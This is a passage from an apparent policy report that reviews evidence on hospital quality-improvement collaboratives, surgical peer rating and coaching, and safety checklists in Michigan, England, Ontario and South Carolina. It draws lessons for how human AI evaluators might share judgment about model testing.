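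About 80% of the completed worksheet entries contained advice on a specific technique, such as quoting one price with the extras included or waiting to offer a discount until the customer's needs were clear. Others contained only encouragement, such as "stay positive". Agents who had written down a technique kept more of their gains. Sandvik and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, because those agents may have differed in other ways.

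In Collins's terms, this knowledge was relational, because the best agents could explain it in a sentence once someone asked. Their colleagues worked in the same offices, and 93% of those surveyed could name three of the top sellers. By not asking, they gave up roughly $35 to $43 a week in pay. One agent said an "intimidation factor" had put her off. In an article from Tulane's Freeman School, *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?* (2020), Sandvik described the sales floor as friendly but said people did not find it easy to ask for help there.

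The control group's results suggest that introductions alone are not enough. These agents knew who their partner was, and the company had told them that the purpose was to get them talking about their calls, but their sales did not improve. The worksheet gave the other agents a reason to admit what they found difficult and a specific question to ask.

Sandvik and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was people's reluctance to ask for help, not a reluctance to give it. This may not hold between competing companies. The agents in the study earned commission partly according to their rank, but helping one colleague rarely changed their pay. An AI tester who asks a rival developer for help may have to overcome both the embarrassment of asking and the rival's commercial reasons for not answering.

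### Quick results and rare disasters

All these trials used outcomes that researchers could count within weeks or months, and participants could see the results too. The clinic in the coaching example found out within a day that some patients could not come in the morning. The trials therefore give little evidence about what a network spreads when feedback is as poor as it was for the Tanzanian clinicians.

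Trials on this scale also can't measure rare disasters directly. Suppose each of the 201 addiction clinics had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. Over 18 months, the researchers would expect about three catastrophes in total, or fewer than one for each kind of support. Even if coaching had prevented every catastrophe in its group, they couldn't have told the result from chance. This is another reason to test AI evaluators on prepared transcripts, as suggested earlier.

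## Whether hospital collaboratives improve care

The addiction clinics in NIATx 200 that received a combination of calls, coaching and conferences took part in something close to a hospital collaborative. Hospitals have run these programmes since the late 1980s, and by the end of 2014 researchers had published more than 200 studies of them. Few of the studies show convincingly what would have happened without the programme.

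### How a collaborative works

Many collaboratives follow the Breakthrough Series, a format that the US-based Institute for Healthcare Improvement introduced in 1995. *Scaling up Quality Improvement for Surgical Teams (QIST)*, the plan for a later trial, describes such programmes as lasting 6 to 15 months and bringing together 12 to 160 teams.

The organisers choose a topic on which hospitals' results vary widely or ordinary care falls short of the best. Experts then turn the research into a package of changes that a hospital could make. Each hospital forms a team from several professions, which sets a measurable target and starts collecting data. A few members of each team attend learning sessions, where they hear from the experts and tell other teams what they have tried. Back at work, they test a change on a small scale and adjust it based on the results before trying it more widely, much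 as the addiction clinic did when it offered walk-in appointments to three callers. Between sessions, teams may also have conference calls, coaching or visits to other hospitals. They compare their figures throughout.

Some networks have no end date. The Vermont Oxford Network, which began in 1988, keeps a database on very small newborns and sends each member hospital a confidential report on its own results.

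### What the reviews found

Schouten, Hulscher and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence for the impact of quality improvement collaboratives*, reviewed 72 reports published between 1995 and mid-2006. Sixty came from studies without a control group. Of these, 53 described specific improvements, sometimes of 30% to 80%, but 37 of the 60 relied on the teams' own reports of their results. The other 12 reports covered nine controlled studies. Seven found an effect on at least some measures and two found none. Most of the nine had important flaws, such as groups that may have differed from the start. Schouten and colleagues called the evidence "positive but limited".

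Only two of the nine were randomised trials. One, on childhood asthma, found no effect on any of the main measures. The other, in the Vermont Oxford Network, concerned surfactant, a substance that helps keep premature babies' lungs open. In the 57 hospitals that joined the collaborative, 54.7% of babies received it in the delivery room, compared with 18.2% in the control hospitals. Staff had clearly changed what they did rather than complying only symbolically. But the collaborative made no significant difference to deaths, collapsed lungs or 20 of the 23 secondary measures of care.

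In 2018, other researchers published a larger review that covered studies up to the end of 2014. They found 220 studies of collaboratives, but only 64 met basic standards of design. Of these, 53 (83%) reported a significant improvement in at least one main measure. The share was lower among studies whose designs could better separate the effect of the collaborative from a background trend.

| Design | Number of studies | Studies with at least one improvement |
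|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Before-and-after comparison with a control group | 24 | 20 (83%) |
| Repeated measurements before and after the start, usually without a control group | 30 | 27 (90%) |

Ten trials are too few to conclude much from the difference, but it is what one would expect if some of the apparent benefit came from a background trend. Improvement in one measure is also easy to achieve when a study has several. When the reviewers required improvement in at least half of the main measures, 73% of the studies qualified. They also suspected that researchers had published successes more readily than failures, and that keen, high-performing hospitals had been more likely to volunteer. However, all eight studies that followed hospitals for at least six months after the programme found that the gains had lasted.

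Results from poorer countries suggest that a collaborative may do little for staff who lack basic training. Garcia-Elorrio and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of the quality improvement collaborative strategy in low- and middle-income countries*, reviewed 29 studies, and the quality of the evidence was generally low to very low. Collaboratives on their own typically improved patients' health by less than two percentage points. When organisers added training, health workers' practice typically improved by 52 to 63 percentage points. Gains that large from weak studies need confirming, but the pattern makes sense, because colleagues can help each other apply a skill only if some of them already have it.

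Zamboni, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives lead to better outcomes?*, examined why some collaboratives do better than others. They found 32 relevant studies, most of low or medium quality. Learning from peers was one possible mechanism, and social pressure was another. Hospital leaders may copy a successful neighbour because falling behind would embarrass them, which could improve care without improving anyone's judgment.

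Several studies in their review had findings that resemble the evidence from business. In a Canadian collaborative of intensive care units, hospitals expected the authorities to centralise services, and their hidden aim was to learn about potential competitors. Hospitals that already performed well sometimes saw little reason to take part. Reciprocity created the same problem among the steelmakers. Health workers in Tanzania valued mentoring more than the learning sessions, and coaching similarly outperformed group calls in NIATx 200.

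The review also gives a reason to distrust participants' impressions. Teams that thought well of their outside support tended to believe care had improved more, but researchers did not find this link when they measured the improvement.

Zamboni and colleagues also cite a more recent British trial of a national programme to improve survival after emergency abdominal surgery. Hospitals joined in a random order, which let the researchers compare those already in the programme with those still waiting. The researchers found no evidence that the programme saved lives.

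Later publications have not settled whether collaboratives improve care. McGowan, Martin and colleagues still described the evidence as mixed in *What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?* (2023). In *The role of QI collaboratives in neonatology* (2024), Bapat and Pearlman credited collaboratives with improving the care of newborn babies, but they described selected studies rather than weighing all the evidence.

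### Success where the guidelines were clear

The 2018 reviewers noticed that successful collaboratives generally dealt with fairly straightforward care, where strong research already showed what to do and hospitals were not following an accepted guideline. Programmes to prevent bloodstream infections from intravenous lines, including the Michigan one discussed in the next section, did especially well. The reviewers thought collaboratives might be less suited to complex problems with weaker evidence.

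Hospital collaboratives got their best results by getting people to follow existing written guidelines. This counts against the idea that they mainly pass on tacit judgment. If they did, one might expect them to be most useful in situations the guidelines don't cover.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Hospitals had not followed the existing guidelines before the collaboratives began, so the programmes must have added something. It may have been practical knowledge, such as how to persuade a reluctant consultant or where to keep the equipment, although deadlines and embarrassment could have had the same effect. Success is also easier to demonstrate on a simple topic. A collaborative on infections can count infections, while one on difficult diagnoses may have no agreed measure, so its successes could go unrecorded.

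Greenhalgh, Darbyshire and colleagues ran a collaborative for ten British long covid clinics from 2021 to 2023, when the condition lacked clear guidelines (*What is quality in long covid care?*, 2024). When they began, nobody had published a large randomised trial of any treatment for it. Clinic staff met online for two hours about every eight weeks, presented cases and research, and tried to agree on what good care was. They had some success in standardising assessment and treatment, but made limited progress on several priorities. When the researchers asked why, they learned that front-line staff disputed some of the agreed standards or thought them irrelevant or impossible to carry out.

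The researchers then sat in on 45 team meetings within the clinics, where staff discussed 244 patients. One patient, who cleaned an overnight ferry, got breathless and dizzy at work. Guidelines recommended a phased return to work with frequent breaks, but her job was intense and she couldn't afford to give it up. A breathing exercise that might have helped had made her more anxious. Her team discussed whether anxiety explained her symptoms and how she might negotiate shorter hours around the night shifts. Greenhalgh and colleagues concluded that staff learned to handle hard cases mainly through discussions like this one, and that improvement money might be better spent on supporting such discussions.

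They did not test whether the discussions made patients healthier, and a local team can reach a wrong conclusion together, as the Tanzanian malaria clinicians did. Still, this example suggests that a network set up to agree on standards may be poorly suited to sharing judgment, even when its members bring cases to the meetings. AI evaluators who want to share judgment may need to spend their time discussing particular transcripts and why they would believe or reject a result. Greenhalgh and colleagues also recommend that anyone assessing a long covid clinic read a sample of its cases to see how staff adapted the guidelines. This is similar to the test on prepared transcripts proposed earlier.

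### Heart surgery in northern New England

One of the best-known collaboratives began when a surgeon questioned government data on death rates. In the late 1980s, the agency that ran Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, sent heart surgeons their patients' death rates and hinted that it might stop paying surgeons with poor results. *Lessons learned from the northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group* (Likosky, 2012) describes how Stephen Plume, a surgeon at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center who received the figures, wanted to know whether they were right. He and the epidemiologist Gerald O'Connor brought in the other heart surgery centres in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont, which were Dartmouth's traditional competitors.

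The five centres agreed on a one-page form to record every operation. The results showed that death rates did differ between centres, and that how ill the patients were did not explain the difference. The group then gave surgical teams regular data on their own results, trained them in improvement methods, and sent them to each other's hospitals to see how colleagues worked. It was a small community, with only 23 surgeons involved in the group's study of deaths between 1987 and 1991.

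Over two years, deaths fell by 24%, which was 74 fewer deaths than the group had expected. This figure compares the hospitals with their own past, so other changes over the same period may explain some of the fall. The example still appeals to people who believe in personal contact, because the visits let surgeons notice things that nobody had thought to write down, as Collins's laser builders did.

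Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, studied 12 hospitals in neighbouring Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting of surgical results. The death rate after coronary bypass surgery at these hospitals fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.5% in 1992 and 3.3% in 1994. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the researchers estimated the fall at 35% by 1992 and 42% by 1994. These reductions were comparable to those in northern New England and in New York, which published its results. Death rates among Medicare patients, which the researchers could not adjust in the same way, followed similar trends in all these places and across the country.

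The collaborative may still have saved lives. Massachusetts may have had more room to improve, and its hospitals may have had their own improvement programmes. Its surgeons could also have learned from colleagues elsewhere through journals, conferences and friendships. Informal contact would then be part of the background trend, and a comparison between regions would hide its effect. But without a better comparison, nobody can say how much of the 24% the collaborative caused.

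The group later studied deaths from heart failure after surgery and drew up a chart that matched each patient's risk to recommended care. The chart codified published research, the group's data and its members' professional opinions. According to Likosky, the rate of these deaths fell from 1.37% to 0.74% between 1996 and 2002. *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement in Cardiac Surgery* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2019) covers 67,942 bypass patients at the five centres. Deaths in hospital fell from 3.4% in 1987–1999 to 1.8% in 2012–2017, although the later patients were at higher risk. Iribarne and colleagues credit the collaborative, but comparing the same hospitals with their own past, even over a longer period, doesn't answer Ghali's objection. The record does show that competing hospitals can share sensitive results and work together for 30 years.

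### Surgeons who recognised skill on video

A study in Michigan tested a part of judgment more directly. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in a statewide collaborative to each submit one typical video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then compared the ratings with complications among 10,343 patients in an externally audited register.

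| Outcome | Surgeons in the bottom quarter for skill | Surgeons in the top quarter for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

Experienced surgeons could thus recognise skill from one video, without seeing the patients' results. This matters for peer review in any field, because the reviewers' opinions reflected real differences in skill. But this accuracy was found for the average of ten or more ratings, and a single visitor might do much worse. Each quarter also contained only five surgeons, who may have differed in experience or in the quality of their hospital teams.

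The finding did not carry over well to another operation. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (2016), Varban, Greenberg and colleagues compared surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their results for sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler weight-loss operation. Complication rates were 5.7% for surgeons in the top quarter and 5.5% for those in the bottom quarter. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (2019), Varban, Thumma and colleagues had peers rate videos of the sleeve operation. The ratings still did not track the overall complication rate, although highly rated surgeons' patients had less bleeding and fewer repeat operations. If AI evaluation is similar, a tester who is good at spotting faulty hacking tests would not necessarily be good at spotting faulty biology tests, and ratings would be least informative for tests where failures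 are rare.

### Whether coaching can pass the skill on

People who can recognise skill cannot always teach it. The Michigan collaborative later tried to teach it through a coaching programme that ran from October 2015 to February 2018. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, the insurer that helped to run the collaborative, describes about 30 surgeons working in pairs, one coaching the other on a video of a past operation.

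Most of the surgeons liked the programme, and many described changes to their technique. The surgeons who received coaching also cut their operating times by about 14 minutes. The estimated 9% fall in their patients' complications was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a 36% fall to a 17% rise, so coaching could have helped appreciably or not at all. The surgeons had volunteered and were not randomly assigned to coaching.

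Randomised trials have given better results, but mostly among beginners. *Video Killed the Radio Star* (Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 trials with 382 surgical trainees and students, 201 of whom received an expert's feedback on videos of their own work. The coached group did better in 14 trials, and the difference was statistically significant in ten. On average, coaching raised final scores by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Eleven trials used simulations, such as stitching artificial skin, and the main outcome was a skill score rather than patients' health.

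*Comprehensive Surgical Coaching Enhances Surgical Skill in the Operating Room* reports one of the few trials of surgical coaching in real operating theatres. Eighteen trainee surgeons completed it, half of them with coaching on top of their normal training. Assessors then watched videos of the operations without knowing which trainees had been coached. The coached trainees made a median of 10 technical errors, compared with 18 for the others.

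Anderson and colleagues also compared coaching with several alternatives, which bears on what contact adds to documents. Coached trainees clearly outperformed those who got no specific feedback and those who got personal feedback without video. They also scored higher than trainees who received training videos or lecture slides, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the largest trial, 71 students practised stitching. Half spent 20 minutes with a coach, and half spent the same time watching their own video and an expert's. The coached students improved more, but again the difference could have been due to chance. For simple tasks, a recording of an expert may provide much of what a coach does.

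Advice from several peers can also be hard to use. In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, kidney surgeons reviewed each other's videos and generally valued the exercise, but one complained that it was "hard to interpret discordant comments". A group can produce a reliable average score even when its members disagree about what the surgeon should do differently. The score is useful for deciding who needs help, but a surgeon can't work out what to change from the score alone.

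Software can even teach some of what a coach teaches. *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* reports a randomised trial of 18 surgeons removing gallbladders. Half had AI-based coaching and half studied on their own. By their fifth operation, seven of the nine coached surgeons reached a good score for the "critical view of safety", a recognised way of exposing the anatomy before cutting, compared with one of the nine others. The profession had already defined that view and could score it on video. Unlike surgery, AI evaluation takes hardly any physical skill, so evaluators might find it easier than surgeons to put their advice into words. But they have no comparable standard for when a model has been tested fairly.

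## The same checklist introduced with and without a working network

Two pairs of hospital programmes come close to directly testing what contact between hospitals adds to a written checklist. The programmes in each pair used much the same checklist, but their staff had very different amounts of contact with other hospitals. One pair, in Michigan and England, tried to prevent infections in intensive care units. The other, in Ontario and South Carolina, introduced a checklist in operating theatres. Nobody randomised the hospitals, and the programmes differed in other ways besides their networks.

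### Five practices in Michigan

Many intensive care patients have a central line, a narrow tube in a large vein, with its tip close to the heart. Staff use it to give drugs and fluids, but it can let bacteria into the blood. The Michigan Keystone project, which Johns Hopkins University ran with the state's hospital association, tried to prevent these infections with five practices already supported by good evidence. Staff had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, choose the vein under the collarbone where possible, and remove any line the patient no longer needed.

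Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, reported results from 103 ICUs. They counted infections per 1,000 catheter days, where one catheter day means one patient with a catheter in place for one day. The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units were reporting no infections. The study had no control group, and the hospitals reported their own infections.

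### Six explanations for Keystone's success

Popular accounts credited a simple checklist. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, called this a myth and proposed six mechanisms instead.

One was pressure to join. Forty units answered an invitation in the hospital association's newsletter, and others followed as they heard about the project, until it covered 85% of the state's intensive care beds. By then, staying out would have damaged a hospital's reputation.

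Another was a densely linked community. Hundreds of staff joined weekly conference calls for the first six weeks or so. After five months they met at a two-day residential workshop, and from then on they had calls every month and workshops every six months, some with as many as 500 people. Hospital teams gradually took over most of the agenda. They described what had gone wrong as well as what had worked, including how they dealt with colleagues who ignored the five practices. They also often talked to each other outside the official meetings, though nobody had planned for this.

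The project leaders also had to persuade clinicians that the infections were preventable, because many had come to see them as a normal part of intensive care. They told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with an infected line. They also showed that some units already had much lower infection rates than others.

The fourth mechanism was a change to daily work. A nurse watched each insertion with the checklist in hand and could stop a doctor who missed a step. This reversed the usual order of authority, and some doctors called the project leaders to accuse them of stirring up a revolution among nurses.

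The fifth mechanism was using infection data as a form of discipline. Every unit received regular reports comparing its infection rate with those of the other units, which remained anonymous. Some teams chose to reveal which results were theirs so that they could discuss them.

Finally, the project had a few sanctions, or "hard edges". If a unit failed to send its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that didn't work, they asked the unit to withdraw. None did. The leaders also told nurses to phone them if a doctor insisted on going ahead with an unsafe insertion. No nurse ever rang, but some got results by threatening to. These penalties were mild compared with those in nuclear power.

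Most of these mechanisms would have made people more willing to follow practices that were already written down. Only the contact between units clearly involved passing on know-how, and much of that was about getting colleagues to comply. Even if all six explanations are right, Keystone is better evidence of how a network gets people to follow a good rule than of how it helps them in situations the rules don't cover.

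The explanations are also hard to check. Nobody had studied the units from the inside while the project ran. Two of the paper's five authors, Christine Goeschel and Peter Pronovost, had led the project, and the three social scientists who joined them worked from the original plan, the leaders' recollections and published reports. They were explaining a known success and did not look at units where the project had worked less well.

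They worried most that other countries would copy only the visible parts of Keystone. They called this "cargo cult quality improvement", after the physicist Richard Feynman's story of islanders who built imitation runways and waited for planes to land.

### England matches Michigan's infection rate

Between April 2009 and March 2011, the National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran a programme in England called Matching Michigan. It covered more than 200 intensive care units, about 96% of those in the country, and used nearly the same practices as Keystone. The units joined in four groups at different times, so researchers could compare units already in the programme with those still waiting to join.

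The average infection rate in adult units fell 60%, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter days in the first group to 1.48 across all the groups at the end. That was almost exactly the rate Michigan had reached. If the researchers had compared the hospitals only with their own past, as the original Keystone study did, they would have reported a success.

But the waiting units were improving just as fast as the participating ones. Each new group started at roughly the infection rate the previous group had reached after training. Infections that patients had caught before entering intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same pace. Units that sent staff to both training events supplied more complete data than the others, but their infection rates were not significantly lower. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much the programme had added to an already strong background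 trend.

### What staff in the English units did

To find out why, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, studied 17 units that were taking part in the programme and two that were not. They spent about 910 hours watching staff at work and interviewed 98 of them. They sorted the 17 participating units by how far staff credited the programme with changing what they did.

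| Response | Number of units | What staff said about the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | 1 | It had radically improved care |
| Boosted | 5 | It had strengthened work that was already under way |
| Low impact | 11 | It had changed little or nothing |

A unit where the programme had low impact could still be a good one. Staff knew and widely used the recommended practices in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme. Most traced their habits to a long series of earlier efforts. One senior doctor said the only new thing he could find was an instruction to wear a hat. In another unit, someone had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan".

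The checklist, which had become the most famous part of Keystone, played a small role. Only eight of the 17 participating units realised that staff should use it during an insertion rather than fill it in afterwards, and only two did so consistently. The measures meant to change a unit's culture did even worse. Three units handed out the safety survey, and three displayed their infection rates where staff could see them. In one unit, the local safety team met only by email.

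Nearly all the participating units set up a system for counting infections. In the low-impact units, this was the programme's main or only change, and some staff saw it as one more report to fill in for the authorities. A nurse described colleagues who got emails from hospital managers demanding data and went "back to just tick boxing".

The figures did not always have the intended effect either. Some low-impact units dismissed a high infection rate as bad data. Others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to improve, although they hadn't always counted carefully enough to know. An AI developer's staff could react to a surprising test result in the same two ways.

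In the unit that changed most, earlier attempts to reduce infections had largely failed. When staff started counting infections, the high rate shocked them. A young senior doctor brought doctors and nurses together and asked an experienced nurse to watch insertions and interrupt if anything was wrong, even when a senior doctor was doing them. The infection rate fell to zero. This unit had no more continuing contact with other hospitals than the other units did, but it had written guidance, its own data and somebody determined to use them.

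Elsewhere, the habits of senior doctors could override the guidance. One junior doctor had inserted lines with only gloves for protection, because the senior doctor on duty did it that way and would not allow anything else. Like the Tanzanian malaria clinicians, this doctor was learning a bad habit through close contact with a more experienced colleague.

### A similar programme without the community

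Dixon-Woods and colleagues concluded that Matching Michigan reproduced most of Keystone's components but little of its community. The differences would have been easy to miss in a list of each programme's components.

| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Workshops for the whole state every six months, usually overnight | Two training events for each group, lasting a day or less |
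| Conference calls | Weekly at first, then throughout the project | Abandoned early because few people joined |
| Leadership | A well-known university and the state's hospital association | A government agency |
| The practices | New to the units as a single checklist | National policy since 2007 |
| Average infection rate at the start | 7.7 per 1,000 catheter days | 3.7 per 1,000 catheter days in the first group |
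| Who counted infections | Infection control staff from outside the unit, at the leaders' request | Each unit decided for itself |

English staff valued the little contact they had with other units. A senior nurse said that hearing from a senior doctor at another hospital who had signed up to the changes had a "huge impact". But people from different units did not meet again after the training, and they had spent part of the training arguing about how to define an infection.

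Without further contact, most staff assumed their own unit's practice was normal, even though practices varied considerably. This finding is useful for AI evaluation because a team that has never seen how other developers test their models may not realize that its own effort is unusually small, and it won't learn this from a written policy that calls for "sufficient" elicitation.

Staff were also suspicious of the agency. Some thought it would use their data to judge or shame them, whatever its organisers promised. One doctor complained that the programme had been "dumped on top of us from above" and would have preferred it to come from a professional society. The agency had appointed a respected intensive care doctor, Julian Bion, as clinical lead, but the programme still seemed like a government scheme. Bion also co-wrote the ethnography, but his three co-authors analysed the material without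 him, and the findings were mostly unfavourable to his programme.

### What England had already achieved through policy

The missing community is only one possible reason why Matching Michigan added so little. Another is that English hospitals may not have had much left to gain. They had been reporting one dangerous type of bloodstream infection to the authorities since 2001. Inspectors gained new powers over infection control in 2006, the Department of Health promoted its own packages of central line practices from 2007, and by 2009 some hospitals risked losing income unless they could show that they complied. In any given month of the programme, almost two-thirds of the units reported no infections.

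This counts in favour of written rules. English units apparently reached a low infection rate without a Keystone-style network, and they kept improving while they waited to join one. Nobody had measured infection rates nationally before 2009, so the effect of the earlier policies is uncertain. Differences in how the two countries counted infections may also explain part of the gap in starting rates. But all 19 units had the five practices in place, whether or not they took part, as one would expect if policy had worked.

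The rules came with compulsory reporting, inspections and money, so they did not work as documents alone. Many staff resented this pressure, which may have used up the goodwill that a later programme needed. The English experience suggests that, even without a network, a written requirement could deal with faults in AI testing that everyone already understands, such as failing to let a model reason step by step, as long as somebody checks that developers comply.

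Informal contact may have contributed to the English improvement too. The waiting units could read the programme's materials online, and Keystone was already famous among intensive care staff. Doctors who moved between hospitals or met at conferences could have spread the practices before their units joined. As with the heart surgeons in Massachusetts, comparing participants with non-participants would not reveal this effect.

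The English result also raises doubt about how much of Michigan's improvement Keystone caused. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 years of data in which central line infections fell steeply from 1990 onwards, so some of the improvement may have been a background trend that Keystone's design could not detect. But a trend alone is unlikely to explain why the median rate dropped to zero within three months, and two later studies suggest that the programme had a real effect. One found that deaths in hospital fell in 95 Keystone hospitals relative to 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The other was a randomised trial outside Michigan, in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the trend. Both studies tested the whole programme, so neither can separate the effect of the network from that of the five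 practices.

Another weakness of the comparison is that researchers observed the English programme directly but reconstructed the Michigan one from the memories of people who had run that celebrated project. An observer who spent 910 hours in Michigan's units might also have found safety teams that met only by email. Dixon-Woods and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can now verify how Keystone worked.

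Michigan's hospital association later set up Keystone Surgery, a checklist programme for operating theatres modelled on the intensive care project. According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, researchers examined the records of 64,891 surgical patients at 29 hospitals from 2006 to 2010 and found that the programme was not associated with better results in the 14 hospitals that took part. The association used a similar approach in the same state but did not repeat its success in intensive care. This fits the earlier finding that collaboratives do best with straightforward care, since surgical complications have many causes, whereas a few well-understood steps prevent most central line infections.

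### A required checklist in Ontario

The checklist in the second pair came from the World Health Organization (WHO). Surgical teams go through its 19 items at three points before, during and after an operation. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. Others prompt the team to talk, with everyone introducing themselves and the surgeon explaining what could go wrong. In a 2009 study of hospitals in several countries, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff began using the checklist, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

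From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals, 37 of which had introduced theirs in April 2010, just before the deadline. It compared more than 200,000 operations in three-month periods before and after each hospital began using a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals that started early, which were presumably keener, did no better than those that started late.

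The Ontario study had no control group, but a background trend is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit, because surgical results tend to improve over time, which would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, questioned these figures in an editorial, and The Hospitalist reported his scepticism in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014). Urbach and colleagues also had doubts, and pointed to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory.

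### A voluntary programme in South Carolina

South Carolina's hospital association worked with researchers at Harvard to introduce a version of the same checklist between 2011 and 2013. Hospitals could adapt the checklist, join webinars and face-to-face sessions that included team training, and have coaches visit them.

*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) compared the 14 hospitals that had completed the programme by the end of 2013 with 44 that had not. Deaths had followed similar trends in both groups before the programme began.

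| Hospitals | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario, all 101 hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| South Carolina, 14 that completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| South Carolina, 44 that did not | 3.50% | 3.71% |

The rates are much higher in South Carolina partly because the study there covered only patients who stayed in hospital, while 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery. The relevant comparison is therefore the change over time. After adjusting for other differences between the hospitals, Haynes and colleagues estimated that deaths fell by 22% in those that completed the programme, relative to the others.

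Ninety-seven of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran some kind of training or special effort to introduce the checklist, although the province did not require formal team training and the hospitals' methods varied. This makes it harder to conclude that the checklist failed as a rule and succeeded as part of a network. *The WHO Safe Surgery Checklist as part of a National Patient Safety Initiative*, a Scottish study, describes the contrast in roughly those terms, with a mandate and limited training in Ontario and a voluntary programme with educational support in South Carolina.

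The two results are also closer than they look. Ontario's best estimate was a 9% fall in the odds of death, with a margin of error from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the data are just about compatible with a benefit almost as large as South Carolina's. The Ontario study also covered only the fourth to sixth months after each hospital began using the checklist, while South Carolina's hospitals had up to three years to get used to it. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent benefits.

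### The hospitals that finished

The bigger difficulty with South Carolina is that hospitals chose whether to take part and finish. Similar trends before the programme rule out an advantage that was already widening, but they can't rule out a change that came at the same time, such as a new chief executive who both backed the checklist and hired more nurses. The state's hospital association had also run more than 50 other improvement programmes, and the hospitals that finished this one may have been more active in those too.

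The Dutch hospital's results show that looking only at people who complete something can be misleading. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it in full, but 57% higher for patients whose teams did not complete it. Skipping a checklist is unlikely to have done so much harm. Teams probably skipped it more often when a patient was already in serious trouble, and Urbach and colleagues suspected that this kind of selection explained much of the pattern.

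Haynes led both the South Carolina study and the 2009 WHO study, and his employer helped to run the programme. Infection Control Today (2017) quotes his view that the checklist can greatly improve safety "when done right". This claim is hard to disprove if only the hospitals that finish count as having done it right.

The 44 comparison hospitals also had some contact with the network. *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Singer, Berry and colleagues, 2024) reports that 64 of the state's 65 surgical hospitals took part in at least one activity. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, notes that the shared educational sessions were open to every hospital in the collaborative. If this contact helped the comparison hospitals, the study underestimated the programme's benefit. But their death rate did not fall, which suggests that a webinar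 or a meeting did little by itself. Monthly calls also appeared to do little by themselves for the addiction clinics in NIATx 200.

Singer and colleagues found that even hospitals with all this support used the checklist unevenly. Observers in ten of them recorded 207 operations. Teams completed every item on the observers' form in 13% of the operations, and at least 80% of the items in 47%. The true figures may be lower, because each hospital chose its own observers and sent in only some of its observations. Given these results from coached volunteers, Ontario's figure of 98% is very unlikely to mean that teams there were going through the whole checklist.

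Survey results were more positive. About 80% of staff in South Carolina agreed that the checklist had made patients safer, but only 55% of doctors and 58% of other staff said their team always stopped at all three points to read it.

Teams were also more likely to complete the simple checks than the prompts to talk, where surgeons and nurses would share their judgment about a particular patient. The prompts were harder to establish even with meetings and coaches. Similarly, AI evaluators using a shared checklist could easily record which tools the model had and how many attempts it made, but skip the conversation about whether they believe the score.

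## Peer review in nuclear power and shared safety data in aviation

American nuclear power companies regularly send experienced staff to inspect each other's plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a peer-review body that the companies fund, organises the visits. Its reviewers spend time inside another company's plant, whereas few members of a hospital collaborative spent time inside another hospital, and their findings have consequences for the plant under review. Airlines rely more on pooling data about incidents. Writers on AI governance often recommend both industries as models.

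### How INPO reviews a plant

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident hurt the whole industry, and Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 new plants that companies cancelled afterwards. Industry leaders set up INPO within months, and every company running an American nuclear plant joined.

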